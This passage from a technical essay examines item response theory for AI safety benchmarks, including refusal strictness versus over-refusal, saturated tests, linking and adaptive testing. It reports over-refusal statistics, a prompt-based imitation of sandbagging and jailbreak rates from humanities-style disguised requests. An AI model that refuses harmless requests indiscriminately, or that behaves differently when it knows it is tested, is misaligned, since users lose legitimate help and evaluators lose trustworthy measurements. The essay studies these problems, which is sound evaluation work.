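If refusal strictness is the main ability behind tests of harmful requests, the model at the top of the scale is the one that refuses most readily, and it may also refuse harmless requests. Correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are typically around −0.7. At that correlation, if both abilities follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average at refusing harmful requests has about a 16 per cent chance of being above average at answering harmless ones. The chance falls to 2.5 per cent for a model two standard deviations above average.

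Adding over-refusal items does not solve the problem if the analyst still fits a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single ability to the items from all eight benchmarks, and the average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. When an over-refusal item has a negative loading, answering its harmless request correctly lowers a model's theta.

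Another of their experiments shows how easily caution can raise the estimate. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. This was meant to imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. When the instruction applied to every item, estimated ability on HarmBench's direct requests rose by a median of 1.69, and by 3.94 in one case, although the underlying models had not changed. Some of the increase may be a real gain in safety, since a cautious system prompt can also protect users. But the same instruction may well make a model refuse more harmless requests, and theta on HarmBench would not reflect those refusals.

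The two-sided model in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, with its lower and upper limits, suits this situation better. The limits differ from item to item, and the range between them can be wide or narrow. In one example, an AI model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, an AI model with a much stronger preference can still choose correctly.

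For refusals, a harmful request in effect sets only a lower limit on how strict a model should be, and a harmless request sets only an upper limit. The table uses invented items with a lower limit of −1 for harmful requests, an upper limit of 1 for harmless requests and a slope of 2 for both.

| Strictness | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 99.8% | 56% |
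| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |

The strictest model ranks first when only harmful requests are counted, but its average score ties with that of the most permissive model, even though the two fail in opposite ways.

A poorly chosen score can reward indiscriminate caution. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues studied, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like this program, labelling only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. It also had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. This score could reflect caution, but a small model may also fail to complete harmful tasks because it isn't capable enough.

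A model may still be very safe without being too strict. A correlation of −0.7 means that the two measures share only about half of their variation, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in one of Anthropic's own tests. The trade-off may also be milder in ordinary use, because OR-Bench-Hard consists of difficult borderline cases. But a ranking based only on harmful requests cannot show whether a model can tell them from harmless ones or is simply strict.

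### Reporting the abilities separately

Supporters of IRT can answer that these problems were found by using IRT, and that evaluators need not reduce everything to one theta. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate abilities wherever benchmarks separate, and justifying the weights in any combined score. An unweighted average of all eight benchmarks counts refusal of harmful requests several times and lets a model raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind.

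They show the effect of scoring direction with three benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. They averaged the three scores and tested how well 25 chosen items could reproduce the resulting ranking of models that were not used to choose the items. The rank correlation was 0.79. Using the same models and replies, they then reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing counted as the higher score on all three benchmarks, and the correlation rose to 0.96.

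The correlations between the benchmarks explain most of this. The average correlation among the three is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3, or −0.18, before the reversal and (0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77)/3, or 0.78, after it. Scores that point in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves the models close together. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the three has a standard deviation of 0.46 before the reversal and 0.92 after it. Measurement error does not shrink in the same way, so it changes the models' ranking more when they are close together.

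However, most people would not want the composite that is easier to reproduce, because after the reversal it measures strictness, and a model gains points by refusing harmless requests. The original average rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, although it counts the first twice. An evaluator who cares about both should probably accept the original average's lower precision and use more items, or publish a separate score for each behaviour. With separate scores, a hospital and a children's homework service could each decide how much over-refusal to accept.

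Reporting each ability separately makes the estimates less certain when scores are near the ceiling. If a model fails only three items on a test, those failures provide little evidence about one ability, and even less about each of three abilities if they are divided among them. Evaluators would need enough hard items for each ability.

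## Does the latent ranking predict better than a count of failures?

Two models that failed the same number of items on a saturated test can get different ability estimates under the 2PL. An evaluator who prefers the model with the higher estimate needs evidence that it fails less often elsewhere. Most of the safety studies instead check how well the estimates agree with raw scores from the same test.

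### A yardstick that favours the raw score

Spagliardi and colleagues judge every method by a measure they call agreement. They set aside ten models at random and estimate the item parameters from the remaining models. They then rank the ten models on a subset of the items, using either theta (estimated latent ability) or raw scores. Agreement is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking on all the items, which always uses raw scores. The published figures are averages over 70 to 100 random splits.

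When the subset includes every item, the raw score's agreement is exactly 1 by definition, while theta's is 1 only if theta reproduces the raw ranking. The measure can therefore show that a short test is a good substitute for a long one, as intended, but it can't show that theta improves on a count of failures.

The table compares the two ways of ranking models on randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Random items | Agreement, raw score | Agreement, theta |
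|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 260 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 63 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| WMDP-Bio | 234 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

For ten models, an agreement of 0.96 corresponds to about three swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking, and 0.91 to about seven. The four extra swaps on Anthropic Red Team could be errors in theta or corrections of the raw ranking.

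The published figures fit both explanations, as the table's invented correlations with the models' true order of safety show. The last column assumes that the errors in theta are unrelated to those in the full raw ranking.

| Ranking from 260 items | If the full raw ranking is the true order | If it correlates at 0.94 with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Theta | 0.91 | 0.97 |

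In both columns, agreement with the full raw ranking is 0.96 for raw scores and 0.91 for theta. But theta matches the true order less closely than raw scores do in one column and more closely in the other.

At least part of the gap may be error. On the full tests, theta and raw score correlate at 0.97 or more. If this disagreement and the loss from using only 260 items multiplied, theta's agreement would be at least 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.93. The observed agreement is 0.91, so ranking by theta on 260 items probably adds some noise of its own. This calculation is rough, and it doesn't show whether theta or the raw score is right where they disagree on the full test.

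Similarly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues judge a short test mainly by how closely it recovers the raw score on the full benchmark. They predict that score with a regression on both the short test's raw score and theta, so the result doesn't show what theta adds. They also warn that a successful short test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

### Do the items need different weights?

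When models take the same items, theta can rank them differently from a count of failures only if the items differ in discrimination. The 1PL gives every item the same discrimination, so only the 2PL can produce a separate latent ranking to test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 1PL and 2PL on eight benchmarks using three criteria. All three start from the log-likelihood, log L, which is higher when the fitted model makes the observed responses more probable. The 2PL can always fit at least as well as the 1PL because it has roughly one extra parameter per item. The criteria differ in how much log L must improve to justify the extra parameters.

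The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If all items really discriminated equally, 2 log L would rise by about 1 point per extra parameter. The other two criteria add a penalty for the number of parameters, k, and prefer the model with the lower total:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a fitted statistical model would predict new data of the same kind. It adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates which statistical model is more probable given the data. Its penalty per parameter is the natural log of the number of language models, which is about 170 here, so each parameter adds about 5.1 points.

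The improvement per item follows from the published differences in AIC:

| Benchmark | Items | Rise in 2 log L per item | BIC prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ORSC | 200 | 5.7 | 2PL |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | 4.5 | 1PL |
| HarmBench | 296 | 4.1 | 1PL |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.9 | 1PL |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | 3.1 | 1PL |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | 676 | 2.9 | 1PL |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | 2.6 | 1PL |
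| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.6 | 1PL |

Every value is above 2, so the 2PL is the better model by AIC on all eight benchmarks, and the likelihood-ratio test gives the same result. Only Health-ORSC has a value above 5.1, so the 1PL is better by BIC on the other seven.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to BIC's heavy penalty, given how widely the fitted discriminations vary. The items probably do differ, but the spread of the estimates exaggerates the true differences because each estimate also contains error. Most of the 2PL fits in this comparison, which used no priors on discrimination, also stopped at the iteration limit before converging. BIC's preference for the 1PL means that the data provide too little support per item to outweigh the penalty for estimating each discrimination separately, not that all items have the same discrimination.

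With more replies per item, the evidence for unequal weights can become overwhelming. Zhang and colleagues had about 6,100 replies per prompt, counting all configurations, languages and repetitions, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 170. Moving from the 1PL to the 2PL raised 2 log L by about 96 points per prompt. Their version of BIC charged about 14.5 points per parameter, because it counted replies instead of models, and it still preferred the 2PL. (The replies are not independent, so 96 overstates the evidence.)

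Although the weights were clearly unequal, the abilities from the two models correlated at 0.977, so using the weights barely changed where most configurations stood. Some neighbours could still have changed places, because the configurations covered a wide range of failure rates, which can keep the correlation high despite such swaps.

Stewart and colleagues tested the weights more directly by predicting hidden HarmBench responses. Nearly all the improvement over using a single ability came from using separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests. Letting the discriminations vary as well raised the typical probability given to the actual response only from 0.769 to 0.773, a gain no larger than the usual variation between random splits.

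Their single-ability 2PL fit poorly, which may matter for Spagliardi and colleagues, who used the same package, py-irt, on nearly the same HarmBench data, though with different settings. Spagliardi and colleagues' ability estimates (theta) on HarmBench still follow the raw ranking closely, but comparing their 2PL with a 1PL on held-out responses would show whether the 2PL's weights can be trusted.

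### Predicting a response is different from ranking models

A statistical model can predict single responses well without ranking language models well. Suppose ten equally safe language models each have a 99 per cent chance of passing each easy item on a test and a 60 per cent chance of passing each hard one. Anyone who knows which items are hard can predict the failures fairly well, even though the models don't differ in safety and so can't be ranked.

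Ai2's BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 per cent of held-out responses, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler rule based on the assumption that a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. But when Ai2 ranked models by predicted performance on random held-out items, the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

The simpler rule ignores how hard each question is. If a model passes 60 per cent of a benchmark, the rule predicts a pass on every question and is right 60 per cent of the time. BenchMIRT can predict failures on the hard questions and passes on the easy ones. Some or all of its nine-point lead may come from accounting for question difficulty. Comparing it with a rule that also used each question's pass rate would show how much.

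The ranking result is better evidence for the raw score than the agreement figures on Anthropic Red Team are. Ai2's held-out items were not part of the test that produced the ranking, so a lucky pass on one item could not raise both a model's rank and the score used to check it. But the held-out score was still a plain average over items, which favours a ranking by plain average.

Accuracy is a poor measure of prediction when scores are near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, a rule that always predicts a safe reply would be right more than 95 per cent of the time for each of the 67 saturated models. Zhang and colleagues instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method assigns a higher chance of being safe to a randomly chosen safe reply than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

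They hid either a random fifth of the replies, all those in one language, or all those from one developer's family of models. The table gives the average AUC for two simple baselines and two versions of their IRT model. The full version has an extra term for each prompt in each language, so it can account for a prompt that became harmless in translation, for example.

| Predictor | Random fifth hidden | Language hidden | Family hidden |
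|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Prompt's average rate in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| IRT without the extra terms | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full IRT | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The full IRT model clearly predicts best on the random split. Without the extra terms, IRT does slightly worse than a lookup of each prompt's average, which ignores which model is replying. Replies here are predictable mostly from the prompt. The full model's lead comes from describing the prompts better, so it is little evidence of whether theta ranks the models well.

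IRT predicts results in a hidden language better than prompt averages do, but this advantage is easy to overstate. The prompt averages are specific to a language, so they are useless for a new one and their AUC falls to 0.5. IRT can use its estimates for the same prompts and models from the other nine languages. A simple baseline could also use those languages, by combining each model's average rate with each prompt's average across them, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one. Such a baseline would be close to a 1PL, so comparing IRT with it would show how much the weights contribute.

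The lookup predicts better than IRT when a whole family is hidden. IRT then has no replies to estimate those models' abilities from, while the lookup can still use the other four families' refusal rates. This is a fair test for anyone who wants to predict how a new developer's models will behave before testing them, but it doesn't test theta as a summary of results, because the hidden models have no results to summarise.

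Zhang and colleagues also found that 43 per cent of their configurations moved at least ten places when ranked by theta instead of overall failure rate. Most of this movement came from comparing a failure rate over ten languages with a theta based on English. Within each language, the two rankings agreed closely, scoring above 0.90 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers did not check which ranking better predicted failures on another test.

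### Does theta forecast failures elsewhere?

Predictive validity is a test score's ability to forecast an outcome outside the test. For a saturated safety test, that outcome could be the failure rate on a harder test or in ordinary use. Spagliardi and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether theta forecasts either of these better than the raw score does.

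The closest evidence is the correlation of 0.89 between theta estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which suggests that theta carries over from one set of harmful requests to another. But raw scores on the two tests might correlate just as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that consequential safety claims need predictive evidence, and that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface".

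Spagliardi and colleagues object to validating one safety benchmark against another. Their objection is a good one if the first covers self-harm requests and the second covers cybersecurity requests, but it has less force if the second makes similar requests in a harder form. Abilities on HarmBench's direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, so results on one form of request can provide some information about results on another.

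Evaluators could run a first check without testing any more models. The Stanford leaderboard has results for the same models on Anthropic Red Team, where most score near the maximum, and on HarmBench, where they pass about two-thirds of the items. Evaluators could estimate theta from the Anthropic Red Team results and test whether it predicts failures on HarmBench's non-copyright items better than the count of Anthropic Red Team failures does.

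### An experiment with models matched on raw score

A stricter experiment would compare pairs of models with the same number of failures on the easy test but different thetas. The analyst would estimate the item parameters from other models and record which model in each pair has the higher theta. Both models in the pair would then take a harder test of similar requests, scored by a different judge. The model with the higher theta will do better in clearly more than half of the pairs if the item weights add useful information, and in about half if they add nothing.

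In the earlier worked example, models A and B both scored 98 per cent, with thetas of 1.84 and 1.59. On 100 hard items with a = 1 and b = 3, the 2PL predicts about 24 passes for A and 20 for B. Even if the 2PL described the models perfectly, A would beat B only about 66 per cent of the time, given the uncertainty in both thetas and chance variation on the hard test.

An experiment needs about 75 such pairs, or 150 models, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 66 per cent success rate from an even split at the 5 per cent significance level. The 67 saturated models on Anthropic Red Team could form at most 33 separate pairs. With 33 pairs, the experiment would have the same 80 per cent chance only if theta correctly predicted the safer model about 74 per cent of the time. The analyst could improve that chance by choosing pairs with larger gaps in theta. Saved versions from one training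 run would provide more models, but each would add less evidence because they are so similar.

A regression could use all the models, including those without a match, by predicting failures on the hard test from both the raw score and theta. But the two predictors have a correlation of 0.97, so only about 6 per cent of the variation in theta is independent of the raw score. The margin of error for theta's separate contribution would therefore be about four times as large as it would be if the predictors were unrelated.

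Several controls would make a positive result more convincing. The analyst could shuffle the discriminations among the items and recalculate theta. If the shuffled weights predicted the harder test equally well, the original weights would hold no useful information about the items. The models should also answer harmless requests, to rule out indiscriminate refusal as the explanation. The analyst should examine pairs of models from the same developer separately from pairs from different developers, in case theta mainly reflects which company trained the model.

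Matched pairs test the weights, but supporters also claim that a logistic scale represents the gaps between top models better than the raw score does. An evaluator can test that claim without IRT by checking whether the log-odds of the raw score predict performance on the hard test better than the raw score does. The logistic scale would gain support if, for example, the step from 0.957 to 0.999 on Anthropic Red Team went with a much larger drop in hard-test failures than the equally large step from 0.900 to 0.942. However, converting the failure count to log-odds would provide the same benefit.

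Failures in deployment would be the most relevant outcome to predict, but also the hardest to measure. An evaluator would need about 37,000 conversations per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, even with a one-sided test. The conversations would have to come from similar users, since a model that receives more harmful requests will fail more often for that reason alone. Developers have enough traffic for such a study, but outside researchers usually do not.

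## Can harder items and a common scale do the job better?

A saturated test gives little information about the safest models because nearly all its items are too easy for them. The direct remedy is to add items that these models fail about half the time. Evaluators then need a way to compare results on the new test with results on the old one, and a way to avoid running thousands of prompts on every model.

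### Aiming a test at the safest models

Hofmann and colleagues point out that an item is most informative for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, where the Fisher information reaches its maximum of a²/4. With a = 2 the maximum is 1.0, but the information falls to 0.07 for a model whose ability is two units above the item's difficulty.

The invented test that models A, B and C took had 90 easy items (a = 1, b = −3) and 10 hard ones (a = 2, b = 1). Suppose the evaluator can add 30 more items. The table gives the standard error of each ability estimate for three ways of choosing them, assuming the estimates themselves do not change.

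| Model (theta) | Original test | 30 more easy items | 30 more hard items (forty in all) | 30 harder items (a = 2, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.84) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| B (1.59) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| C (2.19) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Adding more easy items improves the ability estimates almost not at all. With forty hard items, the standard error of the 0.25 gap between A and B falls from 0.50 to 0.28, and the probability that A has the higher ability rises from 69 to about 82 per cent. The estimate for model C improves most with the items at b = 2, which are closest to its ability. It would still take about 140 items at b = 1 to be 95 per cent sure that A has higher ability than B.

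Capability tests are also short of hard items. Zhou and colleagues analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. They then picked 1,000 items by several rules, ranked the stronger models on each set, and compared the rankings with people's preferences between the models' answers. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.24 for all the items, 0.38 for the most discriminating ones and 0.90 for those with the most Fisher information. These values fit a ranking of only seven models, in which the full set put 13 of the 21 pairs in the same order as people did and the most informative items put 20. The most discriminating items did badly because they separated weak models from strong ones but were too easy for the strong models, which all got practically the same score.

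### Safety tests that still spread models out

No model in Spagliardi and colleagues' data scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) draws the benchmark's 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It also compares three earlier benchmarks, including HarmBench, against a coarser list of 45 categories, 21 of which appear in at most one of the three. A model trained on requests like those in the older tests may therefore meet unfamiliar ones in AIR-Bench.

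That advantage will probably fade. Yu and colleagues note that AIR-Bench is static, so its categories need periodic updates, and that it uses only single-turn exchanges. It also provides no way to convert a score into a level of risk in deployment.

Another approach is to keep the harmful aim of a request but change its form. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote harmful tasks from an existing benchmark in styles borrowed from the humanities. Across 31 frontier models, the original tasks drew harmful help 3.84 per cent of the time, compared with 55.75 per cent overall for the rewritten ones. Rates for individual styles ranged from 36.8 to 65.0 per cent.

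The average safety score fell by about 3.45 in log-odds. If every model's score fell by that much, two models that scored 97 and 99 per cent on the plain requests would score about 51 and 76 per cent on the rewritten ones, widening the gap between them from 2 points to about 25.

### The same trait or a new one?

That calculation assumes that disguise makes every request harder by the same amount for every model. If so, the rewritten items measure the same trait at a higher level. But if the model that scored 99 per cent dropped to 40 and the one that scored 97 dropped only to 70, the rewritten items would also be measuring something else, perhaps the ability to recognise a harmful aim in unfamiliar wording.

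The evidence so far is mixed. In the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, abilities on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench grouped together under refusal strictness, which suggests that plain and disguised requests have a lot in common. But their cohort included many weak models, so the shared factor may explain little of the order among the best. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests provide a counterexample near the top, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked in one order on conversations from real use and in the reverse order on jailbreaks.

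Some passes on disguised items could also reflect a lack of capability, because a small model that misses the hidden aim of a request may give a harmless reply.

An evaluator can test whether disguised requests measure the same ability as plain ones by giving the same models both versions of each request. If the drop in the log-odds of a safe response varies between models by more than measurement error, the disguised items need a separate score. They would still be useful, since attackers do disguise requests, but a ranking based on them wouldn't be a more precise version of the old one.

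### Putting the old and new tests on one scale

If the two tests measure the same trait, linking can put their results on one scale. Linking is necessary because each calibration sets its own zero and unit, so a theta of 0.5 among the models of 2026 does not represent the same ability as a theta of 0.5 among those of 2024.

One method is to include some of the old items in the new test. Suppose two shared items have difficulties of 0 and 2 in the old calibration and −1.5 and −0.5 in the new one. The items have not changed, so the scales must differ, and the conversion that matches both items is

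theta (old scale) = 2 × theta (new scale) + 3

A new model at 0.5 is therefore at 4 on the old scale. Difficulties convert in the same way and discriminations are halved, so a(theta − b) and every predicted probability stay the same. A real link needs many more than two items.

Saturation makes this method less precise. If only one of 77 new models fails an old item with a = 1, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 1, for the same reason that a model with one expected failure has a standard error of about 1. Twenty such items would reduce the standard error of the shift between the scales to about 0.22. Training on the old items is a more serious problem. If it has made them one unit easier, the link will make every new model look one unit safer than it is, and adding more old items of the same kind will not correct the error.

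In the other method, evaluators run the same group of models on both tests and calibrate all the items together. The group should include models that fail some items on each test. The strongest models help little because they fail almost nothing on the old test, and the weakest may fail everything on the new one.

Truong and colleagues linked tests in this way in 2025. They had two language models write 1,000 new AIR-Bench questions each, gave the old and new questions to 35 models, and calibrated all the questions jointly on 27 of those models. For the other eight, ability estimates from the original and generated questions correlated at about 0.81, but with so few models the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

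They also used the AIR-Bench scale to track GPT-3.5 over time. Versions 0301, 0613, 1106 and 0125 had estimated abilities of 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63. The paper dates version 0125 to January 2023 and reports an improvement up to June of that year. OpenAI actually released that version in January 2024, so the estimates show a small rise followed by two falls.

Calibrating new items normally takes many models. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's single pass or fail on an item with its share of passes over many replies. In a simulation, two models were then enough for a reliable calibration. The simulated shares had an error of only 0.01, which takes about 2,500 replies from each model for an item with an even chance of a pass, so the method needs fewer models but many more replies from each. According to the paper, an ability estimate predicts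 results on another benchmark only if both benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. The calculation that links two tests still gives a result when they measure different things, such as refusals and truthfulness, and a reader can't tell from that result alone that it is meaningless.

### A working example from capability testing

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links capability tests on a large scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats each benchmark as if it were one item and predicts a model's score on it as

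score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed, but each model had results on at least four benchmarks, and the overlaps tie the whole set together. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.)

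GPT-5 has an estimated ability of 2.65, and the older o3 has 2.51. The formula predicts that they would score 93.4 and 92.5 per cent on WinoGrande, but 61 and 51 per cent on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3. The common scale is useful for the most capable models because the collection includes hard benchmarks. Without them, the two models would have to be distinguished by a score difference of less than one percentage point.

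Most models still score near the bottom on the newest, very hard benchmarks, where the curve is flat, as it is near the top. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

A safety index could use the same method, but it would not meet all the conditions that make the method work. Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model. They know this is not exact, since Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one with images, but strong models tend to be strong on most capability tests. In safety, models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so an index would need at least two scales. There is also no comparable independent measure of safety to check the estimates against. Ho and colleagues used the length of the tasks that models can complete, and their estimates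 explained 85 per cent of the variation in its logarithm.

Overlap is easier to arrange, and Anthropic already runs some models on more than one version of its in-house test. Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose from 98.51 to 99.54 per cent between July and September, a shift of 1.19 in log-odds. If the test revision affected all models equally, a July score of 98.0 per cent would correspond to about 99.4 per cent in September. One shared model is too few to rely on, because the correction would include anything peculiar to Fable 5. If developers reran five or six older models with every revision, outsiders could compare results across system cards.

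### How an adaptive test works

A large bank of calibrated items, easy and hard, is expensive to run in full, and most of it is wasted on any one model. Adaptive testing gives each model only the items that suit it. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method from educational testing for language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking:

1. Fit a 2PL to existing results, so that every item has a known difficulty and discrimination.
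2. Start the new model at an ability of 0.
3. Choose the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
4. Send it to the model, score the reply, and re-estimate ability from all the replies so far.
5. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The short run below uses an invented bank with one item at every half unit of difficulty, all with a = 2, and a standard normal prior.

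| Item's difficulty | Result | New estimate of theta | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0 | pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | fail | 0.64 | 0.53 |

This model has already answered the items in the bank that best match its ability. The closest remaining item has a difficulty of 1.5 and provides about half the information of a perfectly matched item.

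The method did well on capability tests. In the experiment with saved training checkpoints, choosing ten questions adaptively instead of at random cut the average gap between a checkpoint's ranks on two benchmarks from 14.1 places to 10.1. With 50 questions, the gap fell from 11.1 to 8.8. The scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next.

### Results on safety tests

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six benchmarks. The table shows how many items it took for the method's ranking of ten held-out models to first reach a correlation of 0.90 with the raw-score ranking on the full test. It also shows how well two alternatives did with the same number of items: a fixed list chosen to minimise the calibration models' standard errors, and a random sample on which models were ranked by raw score.

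| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed list | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

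Six items can reproduce the AIR-Bench ranking, but they cover at most six of its 314 risk categories, so they provide almost no information about whether a model fails badly in a particular area.

Random selection also catches up at about 50 items on AIR-Bench. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that this is because highly discriminating items are scarce, so adaptive selection soon runs out of them while random samples begin to include them by chance. The second half of this explanation is doubtful, because a random 50 of the 5,694 items would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 50 most discriminating. More likely, the models differ so widely on AIR-Bench that 50 ordinary items are enough to rank them roughly.

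Anthropic Red Team needs more than eight times as many items as AIR-Bench, probably because so few of its items distinguish between current models. Selecting items still helps on Anthropic Red Team, as it does on SimpleSafetyTests, because a random sample consists mostly of items that nearly every model passes.

On SafetyBench, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling. Random samples passed 0.90 at about 556 items, while the adaptive test had still not passed it at 3,000. A fixed list drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91, so part of the problem seems to be that the unrestricted methods chose items from too narrow a range of difficulty. Poor calibration may also have contributed, because only 19 models were left to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items.

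Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and judged short tests mainly by how closely they recovered the full raw score. With about ten items, adaptive tests had 18 to 34 per cent less error than random ones on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 per cent. By 50 items, random subsets matched or beat adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average across all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection kept its lead for longer, and random samples needed about 55 items to match adaptive selection with 25.

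The two studies have conflicting results for HarmBench at small sizes, possibly because they used different versions of it. The larger study used 296 items, which is close to the number left when HarmBench's 100 copyright requests are removed. Those requests measure something rather different from the rest.

Random samples have an advantage for recovering a raw score because their average is unbiased whatever the items are like, and its error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. An adaptive test has to convert an ability estimate back into a score, and adding items does not remove errors in the fitted curves. Adaptive tests are therefore most useful when they are very short, as in a quick check on each checkpoint during training.

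### What selection cannot supply

Fisher information is never negative and adds up over items, so a full test contains at least as much of it as any shorter test drawn from it. For a model with an ability of 3, the earlier test of 100 easy items (a = 1, b = −2) provides 0.66 in total. Changing the order of the items cannot raise that total, or separate two models that pass every item in the bank.

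A simulation on AIR-Bench by Truong and colleagues in 2025 shows how much the bank matters. With 5,236 questions to choose from, the adaptive test reached a reliability of 0.95 after 31 questions, meaning that 95 per cent of the variation in its estimates reflected real differences. With a small bank it did not get there in the same number of questions. (The figure of 31 is hard to reconcile with the described set-up. Their 1PL allows at most 0.25 of information per question, so simulated abilities with a standard deviation of 1 should require at least 76.)

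The proposed solution is a language model trained to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates and keeps the one closest to the target, with an average error of 0.15 on new requests. But the difficulty used in this check is predicted from the question's text by the same predictor that guided the training. If the existing questions are all easy for the safest models, the predictor has no examples of questions those models would fail.

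New items also become less informative over time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a short test may not stay informative for future models. Adaptive tests may speed this up, because every model starts with an ability estimate of 0 and gets the same first item, and the strongest models will tend to get the same few hard items. A developer that logs the prompts could train on those items.

Evaluators therefore have to keep writing requests that the safest models sometimes fail. They also have to read the failures, because an item may look hard only when the judge grades responses to it wrongly.
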